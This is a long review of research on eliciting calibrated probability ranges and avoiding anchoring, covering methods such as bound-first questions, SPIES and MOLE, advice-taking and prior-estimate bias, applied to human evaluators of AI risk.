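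Eight null results out of nine are only limited evidence that the order doesn't matter, because each experiment included just 154 to 217 people in the final analysis. Mandel and colleagues planned their samples to detect a medium-sized effect, and samples of that size often miss a small one. When they pooled the three experiments, they found a small gain in accuracy from giving the bounds first, with d = 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453). Here d is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation across people. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person who gave the bounds first would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person who gave them afterwards about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the order had no effect.

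Another of their analyses casts doubt on the supposed mechanism. If people use their bounds to find a best estimate, those with good bounds should also have good best estimates, and this link should be stronger when the bounds come first. Instead, the correlation between hit rate and the error of the best estimate was slightly weaker when the bounds came first (−0.34) than when they came afterwards (−0.40), though the difference was well within chance.

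*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) has a larger sample, and its result points in the opposite direction. In one of its ten studies, 1,816 people estimated what share of respondents would prefer one thing to another, for example Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some gave a best estimate before a range or a full set of probabilities, and others gave it afterwards. Best estimates were 0.76 percentage points closer to the truth when they came first (p = 0.047). Hu and Simmons call this barely significant, and chance can easily produce such a gap. One of the groups that gave a best estimate first was 1.09 points more accurate than the control group, even though both had done exactly the same thing up to that point.

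One set of experiments found a small gain from giving the bounds first, and another study found a small loss. The real effect on people like these is probably close to zero, and changing the order of the questions is unlikely to correct a badly anchored estimate.

### Is it worth the extra questions?

Mandel and colleagues argue that even a real gain of this size may not justify the effort. The four-step procedure adds three judgments to every best estimate, so an evaluator would have to give 160 answers instead of 40 for a risk model with 40 parameters. Other uses of the same effort seem to improve accuracy more. In an earlier study, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked for four related probabilities and then adjusted them to obey the laws of probability, which improved accuracy by d = 0.96. Suppose an evaluator says that a criminal group has a 40% chance of producing working malware within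 a year and, later in the questionnaire, a 70% chance of failing to. These answers add up to 110%, but taking five points off each gives 35% and 65%, which add up to 100%.

That argument is convincing if the bounds are only meant to improve the best estimate. But a team building a risk model usually needs the bounds anyway, because an estimate of 28% calls for different precautions when the true chance could be anywhere between 15% and 50% than when it is almost certainly between 25% and 32%. Mandel and colleagues accept that a team in this position may gain a little by asking for the bounds first.

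The effect could also be larger among AI evaluators than in their experiments. Participants got the same payment however well they did, and many were careless. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or contradictory, for instance because the best estimate fell outside the person's own range. In the third, more than half of respondents failed an attention check. Mandel and colleagues removed the worst cases, and the remaining people did much better than chance. But someone guessing how many strangers have petted a cat has little evidence to search for at either extreme, whereas an evaluator with test results may find a failed run that supports a low figure and a surprising success that supports a high one.

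The experiments could also have understated the benefit even for their own participants. Before the first question, the instructions told people in the best-first group that they would have to give a lowest and a highest value after each best estimate. If they began to think about the extremes before writing their best estimate, the two groups were doing nearly the same thing.

### Spreading probability over the whole scale

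A more demanding format makes people consider every possible value, instead of only the two ends. Haran, Moore and Morewedge introduced it in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) as Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. The researcher divides the whole scale into intervals, and the person states the probability that the truth lies in each one. For the hours needed to build an exploit, an evaluator might answer like this:

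| Hours | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10% |
| 10–20 | 45% |
| 20–30 | 25% |
| 30–40 | 15% |
| Over 40 | 5% |

The evaluator never states a range, but the analyst can calculate one. For an 80% range, the analyst removes 10% of the probability from each end. The first interval holds exactly 10%, so the lower bound is 10 hours. At the upper end, "over 40" holds 5%, and the other 5% is a third of the probability in the interval below. If the probability is spread evenly across that interval, the upper bound is about 36.7 hours.

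Haran and colleagues found that SPIES produced better ranges than the ones people stated directly, and that the advantage did not depend on how finely the scale was divided. They also reported that people who had used SPIES considered a broader range of values when they next gave an ordinary 90% range. If that effect holds, a short exercise with SPIES would be an easy way to train evaluators.

Hu and Simmons object that the comparison measures confidence differently in the two groups. A person who sees ten boxes may feel obliged to put something in most of them, even boxes for values they consider impossible, and this widens the calculated range without any change in what the person believes. Two of their studies directly support this suspicion. Some participants first marked the intervals that could possibly contain the result of a basketball game, then assigned probabilities to all the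 intervals, including the unmarked ones. Of these participants, 62% in one study and 65% in the other gave some probability to an interval they had just left unmarked.

To avoid the problem, Hu and Simmons asked everyone the same questions about their best estimate, such as how likely it was to be within five points of the truth. They expected the people who had filled in the boxes to be less confident. Across ten preregistered studies, they were usually more confident, and they were too confident to begin with. In a study of American football scores, for example, predictions were within five points of the true score 37.7% of the time, while participants put the chance at 60.5% on average. Filling in the boxes raised the stated chance by about 4 percentage points compared with giving a best estimate alone. In a later study, the increase was about the same whether people filled in the boxes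 before or after making their best estimate.

Hu and Simmons think that people put most of the probability near their own guess, then conclude from the result that the guess was right. Participants who became more confident often said that the task had shown them how implausible the alternatives were. Those who became less confident tended to say that it had made them notice outcomes they had overlooked. Making people consider distant values therefore isn't enough if they then dismiss them.

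Four of the same studies also compared people who gave an ordinary 90% range with people who gave only a best estimate. In three, the two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their best estimate. In the fourth, the people who gave a range were more confident, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. One reason to ask evaluators for bounds is the hope that this will make them less attached to their first figure. Giving bounds doesn't seem to do that by itself, at least for people predicting football scores and survey answers.

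How much this counts against SPIES depends on what the estimates are for. If the analyst will feed the range into a risk model, a wider range that contains the truth more often is better, even if people widened it partly by filling in boxes out of politeness. If a manager asks the evaluator how far to trust the best estimate, the effect on confidence matters more. Hu and Simmons also found that the width of people's ranges was a poor guide to whether they would bet on their predictions, so a narrow range may be weak evidence that someone holds a view firmly. The correlation between betting and width was −0.05 for stated ranges and −0.11 for ranges calculated from the boxes, compared with 0.28 for their direct questions about confidence.

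Hu and Simmons failed to reproduce the finding that practice with SPIES improves the ranges people give later, so the case for using it as a warm-up exercise is weak. All their participants were members of the public, so their studies don't show how the method affects experts.

Another alternative avoids asking for numbers at all. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make a series of choices in a computerised tool, which builds a range in the background from the values those choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that asked for values directly, and it produced more accurate best guesses. Three-point elicitation hasn't reliably improved best guesses, so a team with time to build such a tool has some reason to try it.

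### Does expertise help?

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether specialists give better ranges, using 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. This design separates the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age.

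On questions whose answers were percentages, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions about quantities, the experts did somewhat better, at 43% against 36%. The experts did know more, since the middle of their ranges was closer to the truth on both kinds of question. But on the percentage questions they also gave narrower ranges, which almost cancelled out the benefit of being closer.

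A range contains the truth only if its midpoint is off by no more than half the range's width. Suppose a novice's midpoint is typically off by 20 points and the range is 30 points wide. An expert whose midpoint is typically off by 10 points and whose range is 15 points wide will miss just as often. The expert's range is far more useful, but the expert and the novice are equally overconfident when they say they are 90% sure.

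The other studies of specialists that McKenzie and colleagues summarise mostly found similarly poor calibration. Currency experts' 90% ranges for exchange rates contained the true value between 40% and 56% of the time, no better than those of informed amateurs. The exception was a group of auditors, whose 98% ranges for account balances contained the true value 93% of the time. But they had detailed training in probability and could revise their answers after consulting the researchers, and the study had no novices for comparison, so their success may have had more to do with the training than with their knowledge of accounts.

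Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' experts also did better than this, with 80% ranges that contained the true value 68.1% of the time, but the online volunteers in Mandel and colleagues' experiments did nearly as well when they too set their own confidence levels. The questions were different, so the two figures don't show whether expertise helped. They suggest that a safety team would gain more from asking evaluators how sure they are than from assuming that specialists already know.

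People who read the estimates may need the same warning. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the first experiment's results on the percentage questions. The students expected novices' ranges to contain the truth 48% of the time, which was close to the actual rate, but they expected 75% for experts, whose actual rate was 44%. A manager who assumes that an AI specialist's 90% range has a 90% chance of containing the truth is likely to make the same mistake, and will find a narrower range more reassuring.

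## Does giving a range weaken the pull of a number already seen?

Many evaluators will have read the last assessment before being asked for a range. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring and subjective belief distributions*, studied a similar situation in two preregistered online experiments with 1,467 people. Their 2024 working paper of the same title describes the first experiment, with 732 American adults. Participants estimated the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome on a Saturday in February 2023. Some first had to say whether the average price was above or below $134, and others did the same for $546. These were the lowest and highest real prices for that night, but participants were not told this.

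Half of these people then guessed the average price. The other half drew a distribution by dragging bars on a chart to show what share of rooms fell into each of 16 price bands between $0 and $799. The researchers calculated an average from each drawing. A fifth group drew a distribution without seeing an anchor. Everyone could earn up to $5 per task for accuracy.

| Task | Average after $134 | Average after $546 | Gap | Anchoring index |
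|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the average | $292 | $481 | $189 | 0.46 |
| Draw a distribution | $339 | $418 | $80 | 0.19 |

The gap was 58% smaller when people drew a distribution. Holm and colleagues' anchoring index, which is calculated from medians, fell from 0.53 to 0.16. The reduction was smaller when measured in standard deviations, from 1.05 to 0.75, because the averages calculated from drawings also varied less from person to person. Asking for a distribution therefore weakened the anchor's effect considerably, but the effect remained large.

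### Different beliefs or different answers?

Everyone then did the other task. When the people who had drawn a distribution guessed the average, the gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups widened from $80 to $145. This was still less than $189, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level. When the people who had guessed first drew distributions, the anchoring effect did not differ significantly from the effect among people who had drawn first.

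So the size of the gap depended more on which question people were answering than on what they had already thought about. If drawing the distribution had freed them from the anchor, most of the benefit should have carried over to the guess that followed. Three-point elicitation also ends with a single figure, so an evaluator who has carefully written down a lowest and a highest value could still go back to the old 20% when choosing a best estimate.

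The chart may have caused some of the improvement. If people put a few rooms in every band just because it was there, as Hu and Simmons suspected with SPIES, the calculated average would move towards $400, the middle of the scale. That would raise the average after a low anchor and lower it after a high one, as happened here. But weaker anchoring would do the same, by moving both averages towards the $363 average of the group without an anchor. Holm and colleagues got almost the same results when they left out the top and bottom bands, so those bands are unlikely to explain the improvement, though the bands between them could still move the average towards the middle. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) reports a similar problem in settings from sports betting to official surveys of inflation expectations, where people's stated beliefs depend on an uninformative default created by the design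 of the question.

For rare harms, a pull towards the middle of the scale could distort the new estimate more than the pull of the old one. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a risk is about 5% and has to spread 100 points over ten boxes, from 0–10% to 90–100%. The evaluator puts 90 points in the first box and, to be safe, spreads the other 10 evenly over the remaining nine. The average, using the midpoint of each box, is 10%, twice what the evaluator believes.

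In the hotel experiment, the drawings improved accuracy. The real average price was $279.50, and individual errors were $32 smaller after the low anchor and $37 smaller after the high one than when people guessed directly. But after the low anchor, the group's average estimate moved further from the real price, from $292 to $339, so the improvement there came from fewer extreme answers. A safety team with only three or four evaluators would probably value that, whatever the effect on anchoring.

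The second experiment tested a different way of entering the distribution. According to the *Pre-analysis plan* (2024), participants would type a number for each price band instead of dragging bars, as in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's survey of consumer expectations. Across the two experiments, Holm and colleagues again found less anchoring in distributions than in single estimates. They also found that inattentive people produced flat distributions when they dragged bars and spiky ones when they typed numbers. Presumably, the easiest response is to draw a level line on a chart and to fill in only a few boxes on a form.

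A flat distribution has an average near the middle of the scale whatever anchor the person has seen, so careless answers can make a chart seem to reduce anchoring. They also make the stated uncertainty hard to interpret, because a tired evaluator on the fortieth parameter of a risk model might look very unsure or very confident depending on the software.

### Narrow ranges after an anchor

The anchors also changed the shape of the distributions. The standard deviation of the prices people drew averaged $151 without an anchor, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one. Without an anchor, people tended to draw a longer tail on the expensive side, with an average skewness of 0.36 (0 means no lean to either side). The high anchor reduced this to 0.05, as people moved rooms from the cheap bands to the expensive ones. After the low anchor it was 0.48, not significantly different from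 0.36.

The result for the low anchor is less secure than that for the high anchor. Holm and colleagues had planned to measure spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and by that measure only the high anchor narrowed the distributions. The low anchor reduced the mean and the standard deviation by similar proportions, so their ratio hardly changed.

Seeing an anchor gave people no good reason to be more certain. If an old estimate affects an evaluator in the same way, the new range may be narrow because of anchoring, and it may also be in the wrong place.

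The false confidence could then affect the next assessment. Suppose two estimates are equally reliable and so deserve a weight of 0.5 each, but anchoring has made the range around the earlier one 11% narrower, as the high anchor did to the spread of hotel prices. An evaluator who takes that range at face value will understate its variance by 21% and give the earlier estimate a weight of 0.56. The error is small for one revision, but it could grow if each new team inherits a range that is already too narrow and narrows it further.

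A problem with applying the hotel result to AI risk is that participants drew how prices varied from room to room, not how unsure they were about a single number. Somebody can be certain that hotel prices vary a lot, and the spread of the distributions had no significant correlation with how uncertain people said they were about their answers. An evaluator who describes how the time needed to build an exploit varies among 100 attackers is doing something similar to the hotel task, but one who gives a range for the average time is describing uncertainty about a single number.

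Block and Harper asked people for ranges around single unknown quantities. In one experiment, people who had seen someone else's estimate gave narrower ranges than people who had not. For unfamiliar quantities, their upper bound was typically 2.8 times the lower bound, compared with 4.0 times without an anchor. A later experiment found no such difference, and neither did an analysis that combined the two experiments.

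The pull on the middle of the range was more consistent. It appeared even for familiar quantities, such as the height of a soft-drink can, where the middle of the range had a correlation of 0.38 with the other person's estimate. When Block and Harper randomly paired people with estimates they had not seen, the correlation was about zero.

### Choosing between values

Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, describe how the computerised tool More-Or-Less Elicitation builds a range from people's choices. For the number of hours an attacker needs to build an exploit, the procedure would work like this:

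1. Someone other than the evaluator sets a starting range wide enough to include any reasonable answer, such as 0 to 100 hours.
2. The tool picks two random values from the range, such as 20 and 60. The evaluator chooses the one that seems closer to the truth and gives a confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain).
3. If the evaluator is certain that the truth is closer to 20, it can't be above 40, the midpoint, so the tool removes everything above 40. If the evaluator is less than certain, the range stays as it is.
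4. The tool repeats this ten times. Whatever the evaluator hasn't ruled out becomes the final range.
5. The tool also infers a best guess from each uncertain choice. If the evaluator chose 20 with 70% confidence, the guess lies 70% of the way from 60 to 20, at 32 hours. The overall best guess is the average of these, without any early comparisons that used values outside the final range.

An old figure should have less influence than it would on a blank form, because the evaluator has to consider up to twenty different numbers. The tool's own numbers don't seem to become anchors instead. When Welsh and Begg asked people how many circles were on a screen, the median correlations between the best guess and the first two values shown were 0.00 and 0.09.

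Clausen and Welsh (2018), in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, tested the tool against outside anchors. They asked 62 people to predict how many points teams would score in upcoming Australian football matches. Each person made five predictions with the tool and five by answering direct questions. Before each prediction, they said whether the team would score more or less than a given number (20, 90, 160, 230 or 300). The correlation between the anchor and the best estimate was 0.27 with direct questions and 0.02 with the tool.

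The direct questions asked for a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate, which is very close to three-point elicitation, and people answering in that format can evidently still be anchored. But no group gave only a best estimate, so the experiment cannot show whether or how the bounds affected the anchoring. The hotel experiment did include a comparison with single-figure estimates, but it asked for a full distribution instead of three points.

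The tool's near-zero correlation is less impressive because its best guesses were less accurate, with an average error of 46 points compared with 40 for direct questions. Clausen and Welsh suggest that the error was larger because the tool's estimates came from a much wider range of possible answers. The tool's arithmetic probably contributed too. When someone has no idea which of two values is closer to the truth and leaves the slider in the middle, the tool records their midpoint. On a scale from 0 to 300, those midpoints average about 150. These estimates are unrelated to the anchor, but they also contain no information about football.

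The tool's estimates cannot all have been of this kind. They followed the real scores slightly better than direct estimates did, with an average correlation per person of 0.17 compared with 0.02, although five predictions per person are very few for measuring a correlation. The evidence was stronger in the experiment with circles, where the correlation between the best guess and the true number was 0.64 with the tool and close to zero with three kinds of direct question. Some of that advantage may have come from the extra time people spent looking at the circles while they made ten choices.

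In the same experiment, the tool reduced overconfidence but produced much wider ranges. About 85% of its ranges contained the true number, compared with less than 30% of the ranges people gave directly, but they were 264 circles wide on average, compared with 72 to 84 for the others. The true numbers were all between 100 and 300, so anyone who knew this could have answered "100 to 300" every time and always been right, with a range narrower than the tool's average. On a probability scale, a range that covered the same share of the starting scale might run from 5% to 71%, which would be of little use to a team deciding whether to release a model.

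The tool could also overstate small probabilities. Suppose an evaluator believes that a risk is 2%, and the tool offers a choice between 10% and 60%. The evaluator chooses 10% with 90% confidence, and the tool calculates a best guess of 15%. The calculated guess always lies between the two values offered, so this choice could never produce 2%. A team using the tool for rare harms would need a much lower upper limit, or a scale on which the steps from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% are equally large.

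### An earlier range as the anchor

An evaluator who sees last quarter's range of "15% to 25%", with the best estimate hidden, will probably be drawn towards the old assessment about as much as one who sees "20%". *The Interval Anchoring Effect* compares questions such as whether people would buy a computer priced above or below $1,000 with questions about a price between $800 and $1,200. In each of four experiments, both kinds of anchor had strong effects, and the difference between them was not significant, though the experiments could have missed a small difference.

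Showing a range could strengthen anchoring when the evaluator has to answer with a range. Holm and colleagues suggest that a distribution may be less vulnerable to anchoring because it is unlike the single number people have just seen. That difference is gone when people have just seen a range, because an old lower bound is the same kind of figure as a new one. The evaluator could start from 15% when choosing the lowest value and from 25% when choosing the highest, and end up with last quarter's range slightly changed.

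The old range is still worth keeping, because a well-calibrated range helps the evaluator decide how much weight to give the old estimate. But the range isn't safe to read first, so the evaluator should see it with the old estimate, after writing down an independent one.

### Experts and informative anchors

Expertise might offer some protection against anchoring. Clausen and Welsh asked people how often they watched, played or otherwise engaged with Australian football, and scored their answers from 4 to 16. The correlation between each person's direct estimates and the anchors averaged 0.58 among people who scored 4 and −0.03 among people who scored at least 8. Across all participants, those who engaged more with the sport tended to anchor less (r = −0.46).

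Frequent spectators could dismiss 300 points as absurd. AI evaluators usually can't dismiss an earlier estimate this way, because a figure such as 20% for a new kind of attack is rarely absurd and nobody has watched hundreds of such attacks. Clausen and Welsh similarly argue that organisations need expert judgment most where uncertainty is high, which is also where anchoring remains a problem.

Professionals who estimate uncertain quantities can be strongly anchored as well. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018), the effect of anchors on developers' estimates was 1.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 among developers who had attended a workshop on biases in judgment. Most of the reduction was for the high anchor. The study tested training and did not ask for ranges, so it doesn't show whether three-point estimates would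 help these experts. Training is another option that a safety team could compare with three-point estimates.

The hotel and football experiments also used anchors that participants had no good reason to trust, so less anchoring was nearly always an improvement. An old risk assessment usually contains real evidence, so some of its pull is justified, and a question format that weakens the pull will weaken that part too. In the earlier example, the two estimates were 30% and 10%, each with a typical error of 10 points. Suppose the evaluator gives the old estimate a weight of one half, and a new format cuts that weight by 58%, as in the hotel experiment, to 0.21. If the risk hasn't changed since the last assessment, the typical error rises from 7.1 points to 8.2. If the risk has drifted up or down by a typical 20 points, the error falls from 12.2 points to 9.2. The same format could therefore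 improve accuracy for a team assessing a fast-changing threat and reduce it for a team reassessing an unchanged model against unchanged attackers.

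## Does recording an estimate before seeing earlier ones help?

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on advice-taking. A participant, called the judge, estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's figure and gives a final estimate. An evaluator who writes down an estimate before reading last quarter's assessment is in the judge's position, with that assessment as the advice.

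Researchers usually measure how far the judge moves by calculating the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an evaluator writes 30%, reads an earlier estimate of 10% and revises to 24%. The evaluator has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the earlier estimate, giving it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the evaluator ignored the earlier estimate, and a weight of 1 means the evaluator adopted it. This is the same w as in the formula for combining two estimates, so a team that keeps all three figures can compare the weight an evaluator gave the earlier estimate with the weight it deserved. If evaluators read the earlier estimate first, the team has no initial estimate to put into the formula.

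The measure assumes that only the advice changed the evaluator's estimate, so it will mislead if the evaluator also rereads the test results between the two answers. It becomes erratic when the first estimate and the advice are close together. An evaluator who goes from 30% to 31% after reading an estimate of 30.5% has a weight of 2. An average weight of 0.3 may describe hardly anyone, because many judges ignore the advice, many move about halfway towards it and some adopt it.

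Across 129 samples with more than 17,000 participants, the average weight participants gave advice was 0.39, below the 0.5 that independent advice should get when it is as reliable as their own estimate. When participants had no information about the adviser's quality, they gave advice a weight of 0.55 for subjective or uncertain quantities, such as stock forecasts, and 0.35 for questions with a definite answer. AI risk estimates are uncertain quantities, so evaluators may give earlier figures more weight than the overall average suggests.

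### Estimate first or advice first?

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared two sequences in five studies. In the independent-then-revise sequence, people made their own estimate, saw the advice and could then revise. In the dependent sequence, they saw the advice before forming an estimate.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments, in which people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. One was an online survey of 605 people, who could earn a small bonus for guessing within three years of the true age. Half read the advice before they saw the photograph. The researchers presented the advice as another survey taker's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually sensible.

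The people who saw the advice first made fewer estimates close to it than the other group did, because they tended to settle on an age slightly above or below it. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect and found it in all five studies. Ordinary anchoring would instead make the estimates cluster around the advice.

People who had seen the advice first also trusted it less, and the second study suggested that this explained the effect. In the third study, they were more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to look for other cues. Someone who guesses 41 and then reads 40 has a reason to believe the adviser, while someone who reads 40 first has nothing to compare it with and may study the photograph for signs that the person is older or younger. But when people guessed first and their guess was far from the advice, they had less confidence in the advice and tended to ignore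 it.

Anchoring and the push-away effect could both come from a habit of moving a short distance from the first number one sees, even though they look like opposites. A short move doesn't go far enough if that number is badly wrong, and usually goes too far if it is about right. Anchoring experiments usually use high and low numbers, so they would rarely reveal people moving too far. In their fifth study, Rader and colleagues used median advice in classic anchoring tasks and found the push-away effect there too.

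Both mistakes appeared in an experiment with 1,232 people. Some received bad advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who read it before guessing stayed too close to it, while those who read good advice first lost accuracy by moving away from it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people who made their own guess first were more accurate overall, but advice improved estimates in either order. A safety team that hid its earlier assessments permanently would therefore lose useful information. It would do better to show them to the evaluator after the evaluator has recorded an estimate.

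The push-away effect may matter most for risks that haven't changed. If last quarter's 20% is still right, an evaluator who reads it first may write 24%, partly because revising seems to require a new number. An evaluator who independently arrives at 22% has more reason to trust the old figure and keep it. Across dozens of parameters, small unwarranted changes could look like a trend. But the size of the effect among AI evaluators could be quite different, because guessing an age from a face is much easier than estimating a risk, and the advice participants received was a number without reasons.

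### The first estimate as an anchor

An evaluator who records an estimate before opening the file has their own figure as a new anchor. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people hold on to their own opinions so firmly that they can estimate better without one. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. About half saw the name of each food, made an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The others saw a letter instead of the food's name, so they could rely only on six estimates from people who knew what the food was.

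The students who knew the food kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. They improved on their first estimates, but the students who didn't know what they were estimating did better. The table gives the average error in calories for all three studies.

| Study | Knew the food | Did not know the food | Simple average of the listed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 | 66.0 | about 55 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 66.1 | about 54 |
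| 3 | 78.2 | 63.9 | about 57 |

In the second study, the students who knew the food saw six other estimates straight away and gave only a final answer, without first recording their own. Their average error was 76.0 calories, almost the same as in the first study. The comparison is rough because the students were different, but it suggests that people form an opinion as soon as they understand the question and favour it whether or not they write it down, so recording it may do little additional harm.

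In the third study, students first gave an estimate without knowing the food, then learned its name and could revise. Their final error was 66.2 calories, compared with 78.2 for those who knew the name from the start. Seeing other people's figures first helped here, which seems to contradict Rader and colleagues. But these students knew little about calories and had several independent estimates, whose average was far better than a typical student's own guess. People in Rader and colleagues' experiments could see a face and had one piece of advice. An evaluator with detailed new test results and one old assessment is closer to their situation. If a team has five independent earlier estimates and almost no new evidence, starting from their average makes more sense.

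In all three studies, a simple average was more accurate than either group of students. For the students who made a first estimate, the average included that estimate and had an error of 55.2 calories, compared with 76.2 for their own final answers. A safety team could likewise have the analyst combine the recorded estimates, instead of letting each evaluator decide how much to revise. The analyst would still have to give less weight to an old estimate if the risk may have changed since it was made.

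The influence of an earlier estimate also depends on how far it is from the evaluator's own. Previous researchers had concluded that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments covering the whole range of distances. People gave the most weight to advice at a middle distance and less to advice that was very near or very far. When the advice was near, they often left their answer unchanged. The absolute size of their revisions still grew with distance. For example, an evaluator who first wrote 30% might stay there after reading 28%, move to 26% after reading 20% (a weight of 0.4), and move to 25% after reading 5% (a weight of 0.2).

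An evaluator can sensibly give less weight to an earlier estimate that is far from their own, because it is more likely to contain a mistake or to describe a model that has since changed. But a large gap could equally mean that the evaluator's own estimate is badly wrong, so it is a good reason to find out why the two disagree before choosing a number between them.

Advice can influence people even when they don't change their answer. Schultze and colleagues found that the closer the advice was to people's own estimate, the more confident they became in their final one. In the experiments in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, advice from a high-quality source that largely agreed with people's first opinion hardly changed their best estimate but significantly increased their confidence. Since people are usually overconfident already, agreement can make their calibration worse. An evaluator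 who wrote a range of 15–50% might narrow it to 22–36% after reading an old estimate close to their own, which would be a mistake if both assessments relied on the same tests.

A team might also worry that evaluators will put less effort into a first estimate if they know they can revise it later. In five preregistered experiments, expecting advice had no consistent effect on people's first estimates. In two of them, the advice followed each estimate immediately, and people gave it slightly more weight when they had expected it (by 4.6 and 2.3 percentage points). In the other three, people made all their first estimates before seeing any advice, and expecting it made no overall difference to the weight they gave it. None of the experiments showed a clear effect on accuracy, so a team probably has little reason to hide from evaluators that they will see the earlier estimates later.

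### Tests with professionals

Auditors do something very similar to AI evaluators when they reassess a client's risks each year with last year's papers available. In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) gave 111 audit staff current facts about a client and asked them to rate 19 risk factors, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Some auditors used a form that already contained last year's ratings and evidence, while others used a blank form and could look up the same information in a separate file.

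Auditors with the prefilled form correctly changed fewer of the 14 ratings. Both groups had access to the old ratings, so the difference came from having them already in the spaces for the new answers. Bonner and Majors suggest several reasons for this. Auditors who are unsure may assume that the firm finds last year's answer acceptable. They may also expect to regret wrongly changing a rating more than wrongly keeping it, and keeping it takes less effort.

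A second comparison in the same experiment tested an instruction meant to address all three reasons. It told auditors that the firm's priority was to get the direction of each change right, and explained how this would help the audit. With this instruction, auditors using prefilled forms did about as well on the changed risks as those using blank ones. But prefilled forms led to better results on the risks that hadn't changed, as in an earlier experiment by Bonner, Majors and Ritter. This is the same trade-off as in the calculations with and without drift. For a team assessing models that change every few months, a blank form is an easy first step, even if the evaluators can still look at the old file.

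Other auditing experiments tested whether the order matters. In one common procedure, an auditor estimates what a figure in the client's accounts should be, compares the estimate with the reported figure and investigates any large difference. In *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) had senior-level auditors form their estimate either before or after seeing the client's figure. Those who formed it first were more willing to consider competing explanations, better at identifying relevant evidence and significantly more likely to detect a material misstatement. All the auditors eventually saw the client's figure, so the result supports committing to an estimate before seeing another figure, at least among professionals doing a version of their normal work.

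An experiment on a related task produced the opposite result. In *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management's Biasing Influence?*, Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020) studied auditors who made their own estimate either before or after hearing from a client's management. Making the estimate afterwards reduced management's influence, but making it beforehand did not. The researchers attribute this to recency, the tendency for people to be influenced more by what they consider last. A later version of the study, *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence of Management Preferences?*, gives the same result and explanation.

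The two results may be compatible. The auditors in Pike and colleagues' experiment had to go back to the evidence after seeing the client's figure and before reaching a conclusion. If recency explains the other result, an evaluator who records an estimate, opens the old file and immediately writes a final number could still give the old figure too much weight. Rereading the new test results before giving the final number might help, although neither experiment tested that sequence for risk estimates. Both experiments used figures or preferences from clients with an interest in the outcome, and auditors have more reason to resist those than evaluators have to resist an earlier risk assessment.

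Doctors who give second opinions face a similar choice. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), by Joann Elmore and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with specialists who diagnose skin diseases from tissue samples. Each specialist examined 18 samples in two phases. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, 149 specialists first examined the samples without any earlier report, then again at least a year later with an earlier diagnosis available.

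The specialists shifted towards the earlier diagnoses, whether these were more or less severe, and some moved away from a correct answer. *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that this also happened to specialists who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. A safety team therefore shouldn't exempt evaluators who feel sure they can ignore the old figure. Elmore and colleagues recommend withholding the first opinion when the aim is an independent diagnosis. Their trial is strong evidence against showing the earlier opinion first, but it doesn't fully test recording an independent judgement and then revising it. Few specialists would have remembered their own first answers after a year, and the trial didn't include a comparison group who recorded a diagnosis and opened the earlier report straight afterwards.

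Some forensic laboratories require examiners to study the evidence from the crime before they see material from a suspect, a method that *Biased and Biasing* describes as linear sequential unmasking. The FBI moved towards this approach partly because of the Mayfield case, in which its examiners wrongly matched an American lawyer to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official inquiry had criticised circular reasoning in the case. An expanded version of the method, which *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, also takes into account how biasing, objective and relevant each piece of information is. A handwriting expert, for example, examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. By the same logic, an AI evaluator would read the raw test logs first, then other people's interpretations of them, and the old risk estimate last.

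Forensic research provides more evidence that outside information biases examiners than that recording a judgment first prevents this. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes a study in which examiners often abandoned their own earlier fingerprint matches after receiving information that suggested the match was a mistake. It also cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, examiners had to mark the features of a crime-scene print and judge its value before they saw the comparison print. The procedure is therefore practical, but because all the examiners worked in the same order, the study can't show whether the order made them more accurate.

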